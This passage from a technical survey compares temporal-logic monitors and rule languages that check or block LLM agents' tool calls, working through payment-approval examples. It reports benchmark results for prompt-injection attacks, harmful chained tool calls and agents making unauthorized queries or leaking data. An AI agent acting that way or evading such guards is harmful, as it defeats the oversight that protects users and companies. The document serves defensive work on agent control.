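A set of values then becomes a condition on bits, which DejaVu stores as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a kind of flow chart that tests one bit at a time and ends in "yes" or "no". The BDD merges identical parts and skips tests that don't affect the answer. For the set of Ann (code 00) and Bob (code 01), it only needs to test whether the first bit is 0.

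"And", "or" and "not" combine or invert diagrams. For ∃m, DejaVu eliminates the bits of m one by one. To eliminate a bit b from a condition f, it computes

∃b f = f[b := 0] ∨ f[b := 1]

so the result is true if some value of the bit makes f true. At the event pay(8), the payment rule gives these sets:

| Set | Codes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Valid approvals so far (m,p) | 00 00 | all four bits are 0 |
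| After ∃m: payments with a witness | 00 | both payment bits are 0 |
| After ¬: payments without a witness | 01, 10, 11 | at least one payment bit is 1 |
| Those that the agent is making now | 01 | the payment bits are 0 and 1 |

The third row represents an infinite set, since 11 covers every payment number that hasn't appeared. MonPoly can't store such a set as a table. DejaVu stores it as a diagram with two questions, so the document rule doesn't need rewriting there.

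DejaVu can quantify over all possible values or only over values seen so far in the trace. Both give the same result for the payment rule, because anyone who has approved a payment has appeared in the trace. They can differ when a negation follows the quantifier. For example, ∃m ¬◆object(m,p) means that somebody hasn't objected to payment p. After the trace object(ann,7), pay(7), this condition is true for payment 7 if m ranges over all values, because the unseen people, whom DejaVu represents with the code 11, haven't objected. It is false if m ranges only over seen values, because Ann is the only person seen and she objected.

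A company probably wants neither version, since it cares about its own approvers. Adding ¬revoke(m) S grant(m) to the condition limits m to people with the right to approve. All of them have appeared in the trace, so the two quantifiers give the same result again.

Other monitors fix this choice in the logic. MFOTL quantifies over all values, while quantified event automata quantify over the values in the trace. The logic in *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) quantifies only over values at the current position, as does Stolz's formalism.

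DejaVu represents values with a fixed number of bits, which limits how many it can tell apart: 20 bits allow 1,048,575 values besides the reserved code. *BDDs on the run* describes a way to "forget" values that can no longer affect the verdict. In the dated log, the monitor can forget Bob once he loses the right on day 3, because no stored set contains him any more and it can treat him as a value it has never seen. It has to keep payment 7 because the agent might still make it.

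*First-order temporal logic monitoring with BDDs* (2019) reports substantially better performance than related work. But Basin and colleagues point out that the time and memory for BDD operations depend on the order of the bits and can be hard to predict. They also note that DejaVu can't compute sums or other aggregates. *First order timed runtime verification using BDDs* describes a later extension that adds time limits.

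### What VeriMon's proof covers

A monitor can also give a wrong answer because of a programming error. Basin and colleagues report that they found and fixed errors in MonPoly over the years, and that their frustration led them to build VeriMon, a monitor with a machine-checked proof. In *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2019), Schneider and Traytel verified a simplified variant of MonPoly's algorithm in Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

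The proof starts from a formal definition of the logic. The definition takes nine lines in the Isabelle file *Theory MFOTL*, one for each basic kind of formula. For example, a formula that begins with ∃ is true at a position if some value makes the rest of the formula true there. The main theorem is that the monitor's output agrees with this definition. The file also contains a test that guarantees finite tables for any formula that passes it, and the violation form of the full payment rule passes.

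Slicing on free variables keeps approve(ann,7) in the slice for payment 7. By another lemma in the file, the events left out of such a slice never change whether the formula is true.

The proof covers the monitoring algorithm but not the code that reads the formula and the log. VeriMon shares that code with MonPoly, and a mistake in it could make VeriMon check the wrong formula. The definition of the logic could also be wrong, and people can only find such an error by reading it. The proof doesn't show that the formula expresses the company's policy.

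VeriMon is often slower than MonPoly and StaticMon, which compiles a separate program for each formula. Basin and colleagues also use VeriMon to test the faster tools. By running both VeriMon and MonPoly on the same random inputs, they found several previously unknown errors in MonPoly. A company could run MonPoly on live payments and later recheck the logged payments with VeriMon.

### Comparison with quantified event automata

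Tables suit the payment rule better than automata. For 1,000 payments and 50 people, the automaton monitor may need about 51,000 entries. With ∃m inside the ◆, MonPoly stores at most 50 rows for people with the right to approve and 1,000 rows for validly approved payments, and a new grant adds only one row.

This is because a QEA tracks each pair of person and payment separately, while a formula with an embedded quantifier lets the monitor discard the person once it has checked the approval. MonPoly also needs no special treatment for payees that recur and need a fresh approval for each payment. A payment to Acme removes all of Acme's rows from the "since" table, and any number of new approvers can add rows afterwards.

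| | QEA | MonPoly | DejaVu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of ∃ | in front | anywhere, if all tables stay finite | anywhere |
| Recurring payee, new witness each time | needs a set variable | direct | direct |
| Time limits | guards on times stored as data | part of the logic | added in an extension |
| Sums and averages | guards and assignments | built-in operators | not in the logic |

Automata are better suited to some rules about counting. If every second payment needs an extra check, an automaton can track this with two states, one for odd and one for even, but temporal logic without data can't express the rule. Havelund and Peled, in *An extension of first-order LTL with rules with application to runtime verification*, make it expressible by adding auxiliary rules that define new predicates. MonPoly can instead count the payments and test whether the number is even. For sums, PyDejaVu,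 described in *Embedding Monitoring of First-Order Temporal Logic in a Programming Language*, lets a rule writer combine DejaVu's logic with Python code.

Speed is harder to compare. MarQ beat MonPoly in the 2014 competition, but MarQ's published timings are little help in predicting its speed on rules with a witness. MonPoly's measurements for the report rule come from an old prototype on different data. A company with a high payment rate would have to time both tools on its own logs.

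In 2026, Hublet and colleagues still list the temporal monitors MonPoly and DejaVu among the state-of-the-art tools, while MarQ appears unmaintained. *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types* (2023) describes an extension of MonPoly that reads logs directly in JSON, a common text format for nested records, and lets formulas refer to fields inside a record. A company whose agent logs its tool calls in JSON could use it to write the payment rule without first converting each call into a flat event.

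## What the rule languages built for agents can express

The monitors described so far report violations. Since late 2025, several research groups have built rule languages that check an agent's tool call before it runs, so they can block an unapproved payment instead of reporting it. Trying to write the payment rule in each language shows which quantifiers the language has, and that blocking calls makes some quantifiers unnecessary.

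### Agent-C: one fixed pattern

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose main building block is Before. The short payment rule, that every payment has an earlier approval, becomes:

```
before(pay(payment=p1), True,
       approve(person=m, payment=p2), p1 == p2)
```

The parts are a tool, a condition on when the rule applies, a tool that must have run earlier, and a condition linking the two calls. Agent-C translates this into first-order logic:

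∀t (call t is a payment → ∃t′ < t (call t′ is an approval of the same payment))

So Before always has the form "for every call at time t, there exists a call at an earlier time t′". The variables t and t′ are positions in the trace, not people or payments. But a position determines all the data in its call, so choosing t′ also chooses the approver m, without a separate quantifier. Because t′ can differ for each t, each payment can have a different approver, as with an embedded quantifier.

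The predicates Forall and Exists also range over positions in the trace. Forall(pay(p), φ) means that every call to pay satisfies φ, and Exists(pay(p), φ) means that at least one call does. Neither predicate can appear inside a Before.

The full rule also requires the approver to have held the right to approve, so it must relate a payment, an approval and a grant, and check that no revocation lies between the grant and the approval. Agent-C's grammar can combine whole predicates with "and", "or" and "not", but conditions inside a Before may only compare values: arguments, constants, outputs of earlier calls, and data from the tools' own databases. A single Before therefore relates only two positions, and the joining variable m can't connect the approval to the grant.

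A rule writer may want every payment to have at least one earlier approval from someone who already had a grant. They can try joining two rules with "and", one requiring an earlier approval for every payment and the other requiring an earlier grant to the same person for every approval. Kamath and colleagues warn that combining Before predicates this way can forbid more than the writer intended. The trace approve(ana,7), grant(ben), approve(ben,7), pay(7) satisfies the intended rule because Ben had a grant when he approved the payment, but it breaks the combined rule because Ana approved without one.

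This extra strictness does little harm in a tool that blocks calls. Agent-C blocks Ana's approval, so it never enters the trace, and Ben's later approval lets the payment through. Every approval in the trace is then valid, so the payment rule doesn't need to check who gave it. Two simpler rules therefore protect the company as well as the full rule would, provided that approvals are tool calls. Agent-C can't block an approval that a manager sends by email.

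Revocations need one more condition. Agent-C can look up a tool's data just before the call it is checking, so the approval rule can require state(has_right(m)) == true, where has_right is a lookup function that the company supplies. The lookup must be in the approval rule because in the payment rule it would run at the time of payment, when Ana may have lost a right she held when she approved, or gained one she lacked.

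Joining conditions with "or" can also make a rule stricter than intended. Suppose either a manager or a director may approve a payment, using different tools. The obvious rule is before(pay, manager approval) || before(pay, director approval), with the payment numbers matched in each half. Each half has its own "for every payment", so the rule requires managers to have approved all payments or directors to have approved all of them. If a manager approves payment 7 and a director approves payment 8, Agent-C blocks payment 8. A single approval tool that takes the approver's role as an argument avoids this. The customer-service rules in the paper use the same "or" for two ways of authenticating a customer, which works as long as each conversation concerns one customer.

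### The check before each call

Agent-C uses Z3, a solver that determines whether any values can make a formula true. It provisionally adds the proposed call to the trace, leaves later calls open, and uses Z3 to check whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules.

If the agent calls pay(8) without an earlier approval, no continuation can satisfy the rule, because the earlier positions are fixed and none contains the approval. Z3 therefore finds the formula unsatisfiable, and Agent-C rejects the call. If a rule instead requires every file the agent opens to be closed later, a suitable continuation exists until the agent tries to end the session. Agent-C also discards a call if Z3 finds no answer within its two-minute limit, so a timeout can't let an unapproved payment through.

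When Agent-C rejects a call, the model tries again. If Agent-C has access to the model's token probabilities, it can go back to the start of the rejected call and regenerate only that part. With commercial models, it has to send the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues prove that a trace that complies with the rules still complies after any call Agent-C allows.

They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and they added 17 adversarial tasks to each domain, in which the customer wants something forbidden. Conformance was 100 percent for all five models, as the proof would lead one to expect. The more informative measure is utility, the share of tasks that an agent completes without breaking the policy:

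| Model and domain | No guard | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 17.0% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5% | – | – | 80.5% |

DynaGuard uses a second language model as a judge, while AgentSpec checks rules that a person has written. In the adversarial retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful goal 29.4 percent of the time without a guard and never with Agent-C. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for ordinary tasks from 333 to 480 seconds.

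Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from the policy text. With Qwen3-8B on the ordinary retail tasks, these rules scored the same as the handwritten ones, but one printed example is weaker than its handwritten counterpart. The handwritten rule for reading a customer's details requires the requested user ID to match the one that authentication returned. The generated rule has a wildcard in place of the requested ID, which is the same mistake as dropping a joining variable. As printed, it would let an agent authenticate one customer and read another's details.

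### FORGE: witnesses in Datalog

FORGE, described by Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, uses Datalog, a database language of if-then rules. The part before the symbol ":-" holds if everything after it does, and commas mean "and". The full payment rule takes four rules, in which e, g, r and a stand for events:

```
Revoked(g,e) :- Grant(g,m), Revoke(r,m), Approve(e,m,p),
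                Earlier(g,r), Earlier(r,e).
Valid(e)     :- Approve(e,m,p), Grant(g,m), Earlier(g,e),
                not Revoked(g,e).
Approved(a)  :- Pay(a,p), Approve(e,m,p), Earlier(e,a), Valid(e).
Deny(a)      :- Pay(a,p), not Approved(a).
```

A variable that appears only in a rule's body, the part after ":-", acts as "there exists", even though no rule contains the symbol ∃. In the rule for Approved(a), these variables are e, m and p. The rule applies to every choice of values that makes its body true, so one suitable approval is enough to derive Approved(a). In logical notation, ∀a∀e (body → Approved(a)) means the same as ∀a ((∃e body) → Approved(a)).

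In the rule for Valid(e), the joining variable m appears in both the approval and the grant, so both must name the same person. The first two rules together reproduce the "since" formula, because they require a grant with no revocation between it and the approval.

Negation provides "for all". For the rule that one approver must have read every document attached to a payment, a writer first defines who missed one:

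```
Missed(m,p)  :- Approve(e,m,p), Attach(d,p), not Read(m,d).
Covered(p)   :- Approve(e,m,p), not Missed(m,p).
Deny(a)      :- Pay(a,p), not Covered(p).
```

The condition that an approver has read every document is written as "there is no document that the approver has not read", the same double negation that MonPoly needs. FORGE requires negation to be stratified, which means that no fact may depend on its own absence. Each set of facts then has exactly one result, and the evaluation always terminates.

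### Chains of delegation

Datalog can also define a relation in terms of itself. Suppose that the company's owner can pass on the right to approve, and so can anyone who receives it:

```
MayApprove(m) :- Owner(m).
MayApprove(m) :- Delegate(n,m), MayApprove(n).
```

If the owner delegates to Ana, Ana to Ben and Ben to Cleo, the engine derives the right for the owner first, then for Ana, Ben and Cleo. It stops when the rules yield nothing new. The same rules handle a chain of twenty people in more rounds, whereas a fixed list of quantifiers can only follow chains up to a fixed length. If Dan and Eve delegate to each other but neither has received the right from anyone else, the engine doesn't derive it for either of them.

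Blocking can again make recursion unnecessary in some cases. If a tool refuses every delegation by someone who is neither the owner nor an earlier recipient, each delegation is valid when it enters the trace, so the whole chain leads back to the owner. Agent-C can check this with a single Before. Recursion is needed when someone in the middle of the chain loses the right and everyone further down should lose it too. In the Datalog version, removing the owner's delegation to Ana also removes the derivations for Ben and Cleo.

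The two rules describe only one moment. To check whether Ben had the right to approve payment 7 when he did, a company has to add the approval event as a second argument, MayApprove(m,e), and use only the delegations in force at e. Otherwise, withdrawing a delegation later would invalidate approvals that were valid when Ben gave them.

### What "earlier" means in FORGE

FORGE arranges events in a graph instead of a single sequence. An edge from one event to another means that the earlier event may have influenced the later one. This suits systems in which several agents work at once, where an approval may precede a payment but never reach the agent that pays.

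FORGE tends to add extra edges. For example, each new message from a language model depends on every message in the history that the model received. Palumbo and colleagues call extra edges conservative because they may cause stronger blocking. This is true of their rules against data leaks, where a link to an untrusted document counts against an action. In a rule that needs a witness, an extra edge can have the opposite effect, because it can link a payment to an irrelevant approval and so permit the payment. The four payment rules avoid this by also matching the payment number.

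The evaluation's closest match to the payment rule comes from MALADE, a pharmacology system. Its agents query a US Food and Drug Administration database of drug labels, and each query needs an earlier approval in the same agent session. The approval is a variable that appears only in the rule's body. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none and still answered correctly in all 15. Mean running time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, partly because agents had to seek approval and retry after a denial.

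Other tests covered business rules and attacks. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, three commercial models completed 81.5 percent of airline tasks with FORGE and 74.7 percent without it. For retail tasks, the figures were 87.4 and 86.3 percent. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds on the server. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of hidden malicious instructions, one FORGE policy cut the attack success rate from 14.1 to 0.9 percent but also cut completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. The choice of policy can therefore matter far more than the speed of the check.

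Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their Datalog has no built-in notion of time and suggest adding operators like those of metric first-order temporal logic. As the payment example shows, rules about past order don't need such operators. Rules with time limits are awkward without them because the writer has to record and compare timestamps by hand. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, point out another limitation, which is that a FORGE policy can require something to have happened before an action but can't require a follow-up afterwards.

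### LeanGuard: scopes in place of quantifiers

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) has temporal operators but no quantifiers over data. It is written in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks proofs. Its operators PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE correspond to ●, ◆ and S, and each can have a time limit. A rule can also limit them to a scope, meaning the events that share a principal (the person or account acting), a conversation or a resource.

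A scope is like a slice but can keep events that a slice leaves out. Unlike the slice for payment 7, a scope on payment 7 keeps approve(ana,7), with its data. The short rule, which requires ONCE approve within this payment's events, therefore works without a quantifier.

Slicing fails on the full rule if the writer scopes it to the payment. The event grant(ana) concerns no particular payment, so the scope removes it, and no approver appears to have the right. A second scope inside the first doesn't help, because it can only select from the events that remain.

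The definition of the language offers a way around this, because a scope takes its value from the event at which it opens. The writer can search the whole history for an approval of the proposed payment and open the scope there:

ONCE (approves this payment ∧ within the same principal: (¬revoke SINCE grant))

At approve(ana,7), the inner scope selects Ana's events, which are searched for her grant. At approve(ben,7), it would select Ben's. The scope therefore replaces the joining variable, if the log records the approver as the principal of both the approval and the grant. But it can express only that two events share a value, and a rule that two different people must approve each payment requires the values to differ.

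For such cases, LeanGuard lets the rule writer define a custom predicate in Lean that inspects several past events at once. The predicate can search for two different approvers or follow a delegation chain, but the search is ordinary program code.

Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every formula and every history, LeanGuard's evaluator returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the formula under a separately defined temporal logic. They extend the result to the full decision on whether to admit a call. The proof takes each predicate as given, so it does not rule out a custom predicate that searches for the approver incorrectly. It also does not cover the translation of the written policy into Lean or the component that reports the state of the environment.

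The decision also depends on whether the data is complete. LeanGuard distinguishes a false predicate from one it can't evaluate, and it blocks the call when evaluation fails. Otherwise, a missing revocation record could make ¬revoke true and permit a payment.

In tests with five Qwen models on 278 τ²-bench tasks, unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, while LeanGuard let none through. Task success was 72.7 percent without LeanGuard and 70.9 percent with it when agents received an explanation of each denial, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Without explanations, success fell to 68.9 percent. On another benchmark, DTap, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, mainly because the policy in that test granted no permission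 to write data.

### MENTOR: a formula for each binding

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) is closest to plain slicing. Its rules use propositional temporal logic, which has no quantifiers, but the propositions can have parameters. In the paper's example, an agent must check the distance between two cities before booking travel between them. MENTOR tracks each pair of cities separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

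The corresponding payment formula is ¬pay(p) W approved(p), where W ("weak until") forbids the payment until the approval occurs, or forever if it never occurs. This works because approved(p) omits the approver. If the formula included the approver's name, MENTOR would wrongly require every approver to approve every payment. Slicing on both variables can cause the same error.

For the full rule, the writer can split the conditions as in Agent-C. A second formula, ¬approves(m) W granted(m), forbids each person from approving before receiving the right. A third, □(revoked(m) → (¬approves(m) W granted(m))), forbids a person from approving after each revocation until there is a new grant. Each formula concerns only one person or one payment, so none needs a witness. As before, this works only if MENTOR can block the invalid approvals.

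Z3 checks separate constraints on the arguments of a call. These contain no quantifiers either. They can use facts from the history, such as whether the traveller has established an urgent reason for flying business class, but only as a fixed "true" or "false". A constraint could use validly_approved(p) in the same way, but whatever computes that value would have to find the approver, because Z3 receives only the result. Z3 does search for values for the arguments of the proposed call, and MENTOR uses this to suggest corrections.

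MENTOR's main advantage is that it can recommend a next step as well as block a bad one. It uses its formulas to compute which calls would make compliance impossible and which would bring the agent closer to finishing. Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded in all five runs of a task. With MENTOR, this rate rose from 62 to 77 percent for GPT-5.4 mini in one domain of the MANTRA benchmark, and from 0 to 76 percent for Llama 3.1 on banking tasks in another benchmark, AgentORCA. A language model writes the formulas from a manual, and Anand and colleagues note that their tests don't prove the formulas capture every requirement.

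### Four harder rules

The table compares how the languages handle the full payment rule and three variations. "Lookup" means the company's own code has to find the answer and pass it to the rule.

| Rule | Agent-C | FORGE | LeanGuard | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approver held the right when approving | block invalid approvals | direct | scope opened at the approval | block invalid approvals |
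| Each payment to the same payee needs a fresh approval | lookup | extra rule with negation | SINCE | direct, without names |
| Two different people approve | separate tool for the second approval | direct | custom predicate | lookup |
| Losing a delegated right also removes it further down the chain | lookup | recursion | custom predicate | lookup |

The fresh-approval rule requires an approval before each payment, with no other payment in between. Agent-C can't express this directly because its Before relates only two calls. Agent-C can check that two approvers are different people if the second approval has its own tool, because the names can then be compared when that tool is called. In FORGE, a single rule can check this with Approve(e,m,p), Approve(f,n,p) and m ≠ n in its body.

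## Which agent authorization rules need a witness

A monitor can check many published rules for agents without searching for a witness, even when the rules require an earlier event. The table sorts ten rules, most from published policies and protocols, by the tests given earlier for choosing quantifiers. A variable is "droppable" if its "there exists" can move inwards to a single event, so the monitor can ignore the variable's value.

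| Rule | What must exist | Variable |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the customer before reading an order | an authentication of the order's owner | none, since an order has one owner |
| Buy only with the user's signed mandate | a mandate | none, since the request includes it |
| Use a supplier's data only with its consent | consent from that supplier | none |
| Message patients only after a recent database query | a query | droppable |
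| Confirm each change with the customer | a proposal that the customer accepted | joining |
| Somebody other than the requester approves | an approver | joining |
| Two different people approve | two approvers | two joining |
| The approver holds the required role | an approver | joining |
| Pay only payees that a lookup returned | a lookup | joining |
| Scan every edit before publishing code | a scan for each edit | "there exists" inside a second "for all" |

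### Rules whose witness is already known

The retail policy in *τ-bench* (2024) tells the agent to authenticate the customer first, "by locating their user id via email, or via name + zip code". Let auth(u) mean that the agent has authenticated user u, and owner(o,u) that order o belongs to u. A breach is then

read(o) ∧ ¬∃u (owner(o,u) ∧ ◆auth(u))

Each order has only one owner, so u has only one possible value here and doesn't act as a joining variable. If the company's software looks up the owner and logs read(o,u), the breach becomes read(o,u) ∧ ¬◆auth(u), which slicing can check. Kamath and colleagues put the lookup inside their Agent-C rule, which compares the order's recorded owner with the user ID that the authentication tool returned. The rule uses a wildcard for the email address because the address appears only in the authentication call.

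The same policy allows the agent to help only one user per conversation. The monitor doesn't need a prefix quantifier to check this, even though the rule sounds like "there exists one user whom every action concerns". A breach consists of actions for two different users, serve(u) ∧ ◆serve(v) ∧ u ≠ v, and both values come from real events. Plain slicing still fails because serve appears with two different variables.

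Payment protocols avoid searching for the witness by making the buyer's agent send it. The Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, authorizes purchases through signed records called mandates and requires deterministic code, not a language model, to validate them. According to *ActWithin* (2026), a Payment Mandate in version 0.2 fixes the payee, the amount, the payment instrument and the checkout it belongs to. The *ap2 mandates* extension of UCP, a shopping protocol for agents, forbids a business to complete a checkout if the request lacks a checkout mandate. The merchant then verifies the signature and checks that the mandate belongs to the signed checkout, as *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes.

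A search does take place when the user isn't present. The user signs an "open" mandate in advance, which sets limits on what the agent may buy. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), the agent then selects an open mandate whose limits cover the purchase, and creates and signs a "closed" mandate that refers back to it. So the agent finds the witness for "there exists an open mandate that covers this purchase", and the other parties only check that witness and whether the mandate has already been used. Two purchases with the same single-use mandate are a breach, which slicing on the mandate finds. AP2 also supports total budgets and limits on the number of purchases, which require the verifier to add or count.

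### Consent and patient data in Maris

*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies metric first-order temporal logic to teams of agents. Before an agent sends a message or calls a tool, Maris adds the proposed action to the log and runs MonPoly on the extended log. If MonPoly reports a violation, Maris blocks the action, masks some fields or issues a warning, depending on the policy.

The Maris evaluation covered three systems, for hospital outreach, supply-chain planning and travel booking, with 20 queries each. In the simulated attacks on the hospital and travel systems, a compromised agent obtained private data in 75 to 100 percent of queries without Maris and in none with it. The agents still completed all their tasks in those tests, and the policy checks took 4.9 percent of running time on average.

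Most of these policies simply ban a type of message, such as customers' flight details sent to the hotel agent, and don't depend on the past. The supply-chain policy does. An agent may read a supplier's data only if

◆consent(s) ∧ ¬◆revoke(s)

Cui and colleagues write this out three times, once for each supplier's name. A single rule with the variable s would cover any number of suppliers. The attempt to read the data gives s its value, so the rule needs no "there exists".

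Once a supplier revokes consent, ¬◆revoke(s) stays false forever, so Maris keeps blocking access even if the supplier consents again. The "since" formula ¬revoke(s) S consent(s) would permit access after the second consent. The tests couldn't reveal this difference because they injected only one consent and then one revocation.

The hospital policy has four existential variables. An agent may send outreach messages only if

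∃a ∃c ∃x ∃y ◆[0,3600] query(a,c,x,y)

where a is the analyst who ran the query, c is a medical condition, x and y are age limits, and the time is in seconds. Each variable appears only in the query event, so the monitor can drop all four. The formula means only that somebody queried the patient database in the last hour.

The written requirement is stronger than the formula. It restricts messages to recently queried patient data, since patients may have opted out or changed their number. The formula would accept messages to last week's list of diabetes patients if an analyst had just run a query about colon cancer. A closer version is message(x) → ◆[0,3600] returned(x), where x is a patient. It also needs no search, because the message supplies x. Maris already splits patient lists in messages between agents into one event per patient, and would have to do the same for the outreach call.

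Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4o write the formula for this rule ten times. All ten versions detected the violation in the test log, and nine accepted the valid workflow. But the violating log contained no query, so the test can't show whether a formula connects the right values. Even a formula that accepts any query would pass.

### A "yes" and the proposal it answers

Before an agent changes a booking or an order, the *τ-bench* policy requires it to "list the action detail and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes)". *τ²-Bench* (2025) keeps almost the same wording. The customer's "yes" usually doesn't say what it refers to. That information is in the agent's proposal, so the rule involves three events:

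- propose(q,d): in message q, the agent proposes change d.
- yes(q): the customer agrees to message q.
- change(d): the agent makes change d.

The rule is violated when change(d) ∧ ¬∃q ◆(yes(q) ∧ ◆propose(q,d)) holds. Here q is a joining variable, which ties the customer's "yes" to the message that proposed the change. Suppose the agent proposes a cancellation in message 1 and an exchange in message 2, and the customer accepts only message 2. If the agent then cancels the order, a monitor that ignores q fails to flag the cancellation, because a proposal to cancel was followed by a "yes".

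Palumbo and colleagues formalize this rule for FORGE in two ways. Their airline policy accepts a confirmation anywhere in the user messages that led to the action and doesn't link it to a reservation. The policy needs no variables as a result, but it can't check whether the user said "yes" to that particular change. In their retail policy, an earlier confirmation still counts only if the agent's proposal matches the arguments of the call and the specific order.

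Another approach is to require each call to identify its confirmation, as payment protocols do with mandates. In one of the policy designs by Sankar and colleagues, a call that needs approval must include a confirmation that no earlier call has used. They prove in Lean that LeanGuard never admits such a call without an unused confirmation. The monitor doesn't have to search for a matching confirmation, and each confirmation covers only one action.

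### Rules about who approved

Companies often require a second person to approve a payment, so that nobody can both request and approve it. With request(m,p) for "person m requests payment p", the violation form is

pay(p) ∧ ¬∃m (◆approve(m,p) ∧ ¬◆request(m,p))

Here m is a joining variable because the monitor must find someone who approved the payment and didn't request it. Removing the names would make the rule impossible to satisfy for any payment that somebody requested.

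If approvals are tool calls, a guard can again block calls instead of searching. It blocks approve(m,p) if m has already requested p, and separately checks that every payment has an approval. The forbidden pattern, approve(m,p) ∧ ◆request(m,p), contains both variables in one event, so slicing can check it. The guard must also block request(m,p) if m has already approved p. Otherwise, Ana could approve payment 7 and then request it.

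Requiring two different approvers adds another joining variable:

pay(p) ∧ ¬∃m ∃n (m ≠ n ∧ ◆approve(m,p) ∧ ◆approve(n,p))

Without m ≠ n, both variables could be dropped, and one approval would satisfy both halves. A monitor that can count, such as MonPoly, can instead count the people m for whom ◆approve(m,p) holds. Its table has one row for each person and payment, so somebody who approves twice still counts once. The rule writer should define a breach as "the count is not at least 2", with the negation outside the count. A payment without approvals has no rows to count, so the condition "the count is less than 2" may produce no result and miss the worst case.

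A rule that requires the approver to hold a particular role has the same form as the full payment rule, in which m joins the approval and the grant. Published agent policies tend to be simpler. In MALADE, the drug-label system described earlier, each query needs an approval and a user with the role "fda-access". This role belongs to the user the agent acts for, not to the approver, so the monitor can check the role at the time of the query without a witness.

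MALADE's approval needs a witness. The Datalog rule requires the approval to be confirmed and to belong to the current session, but both conditions describe the same event. If the log recorded approved(s) for session s, the rule wouldn't need the event's identifier. It would still need the session, because each delegation to the database agent starts a new session that needs its own approval.

Palumbo and colleagues also built a policy for OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents. It allows project information to reach an outside client only after a vice president approves. The policy checks for a result from an approval tool that contains the word "approved". The tool's name includes the role, so the monitor doesn't need to identify the vice president. The approval doesn't identify a project, so the rule doesn't check whether the vice president approved this particular disclosure.

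### A scan for every edit

The clearest published example of a second "for all" comes from another FORGE policy, for the coding agent in VS Code Copilot Chat. The agent may publish its code only if a passing security scan has followed every edit. Let e stand for an edit and s for a scan. The violation form is

push ∧ ◆edit(e) ∧ ¬∃s covers(s,e)

where covers(s,e) means that scan s passed and took edit e into account. Different edits may have different scans, as in the shared-reading rule for documents, and the monitor can likewise report which edit lacks one. A scan that the agent runs before editing doesn't count.

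Whether this rule needs quantifiers depends on how the log represents time. If only one event happens at a time and each scan covers the whole project, a passing scan after the last edit covers all earlier edits. A breach is then a push with no passing scan since some edit, written push ∧ (¬pass S edit), which has no variables.

This shortcut fails when a scan and an edit overlap. A scan may start before an edit and finish after it, so it appears later in the log even though it didn't examine the new code. FORGE therefore requires a path in its event graph from the edit to the scan. The variable s must then stand for a single scan that both passed and depends on this edit.

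In Palumbo and colleagues' example, the agent writes a search function that allows SQL injection, an attack in which user input runs as a database command. The unit tests pass, but FORGE blocks the push because no scan covers the edit. The agent runs the scan, which finds the flaw. It then fixes the code and scans again before publishing.

### Testing temporal rules on recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested temporal rules on recordings that other researchers had published, without running any agents themselves. Their program converted each recorded tool call into an event, and a monitor checked the resulting trace. Using recordings makes it possible to compare several rules on exactly the same behaviour, but it can't show what an agent would do after a blocked call.

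The recordings came from the AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge benchmarks. AgentDojo covers hidden malicious instructions. STAC contains 483 attacks that combine individually harmless calls into a harmful sequence. R-Judge contains 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, one for each of these types of action:

- destroying something, such as deleting a file or cancelling an order
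- switching off a protection
- committing money
- sending data out
- operating or reconfiguring a device

Each rule requires an earlier approval, as in □∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a)). The program classified tools by keywords in their names. In STAC chain 395, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deletes the entry. The first two calls produce no events, and the last two become approval(395) and destructive(395), so the chain satisfies the rule.

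| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Ordinary GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Unsafe records in R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| Safe records in R-Judge | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

MonPoly, VeriMon, DejaVu and the team's own program all reported 347 violations for STAC. Of the successful AgentDojo attacks, 52.4 percent broke a rule before the final harmful call, so a guard would have had time to intervene.

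These results are weak evidence about witnesses, because none of the five rules needs a joining witness. Each rule binds only one variable, which gets its value from the risky action. In the STAC version, that variable is the number of the chain, so any earlier approval in the chain permits any later action, even if the user approved deleting one file and the agent deletes another.

The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so there the rules flag every action of a risky type. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would give the same results. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also 79.2 percent of ordinary runs, because both usually involve paying someone. Kekatos and colleagues therefore regard the general rules as a way to select runs for human review, not as a basis for blocking.

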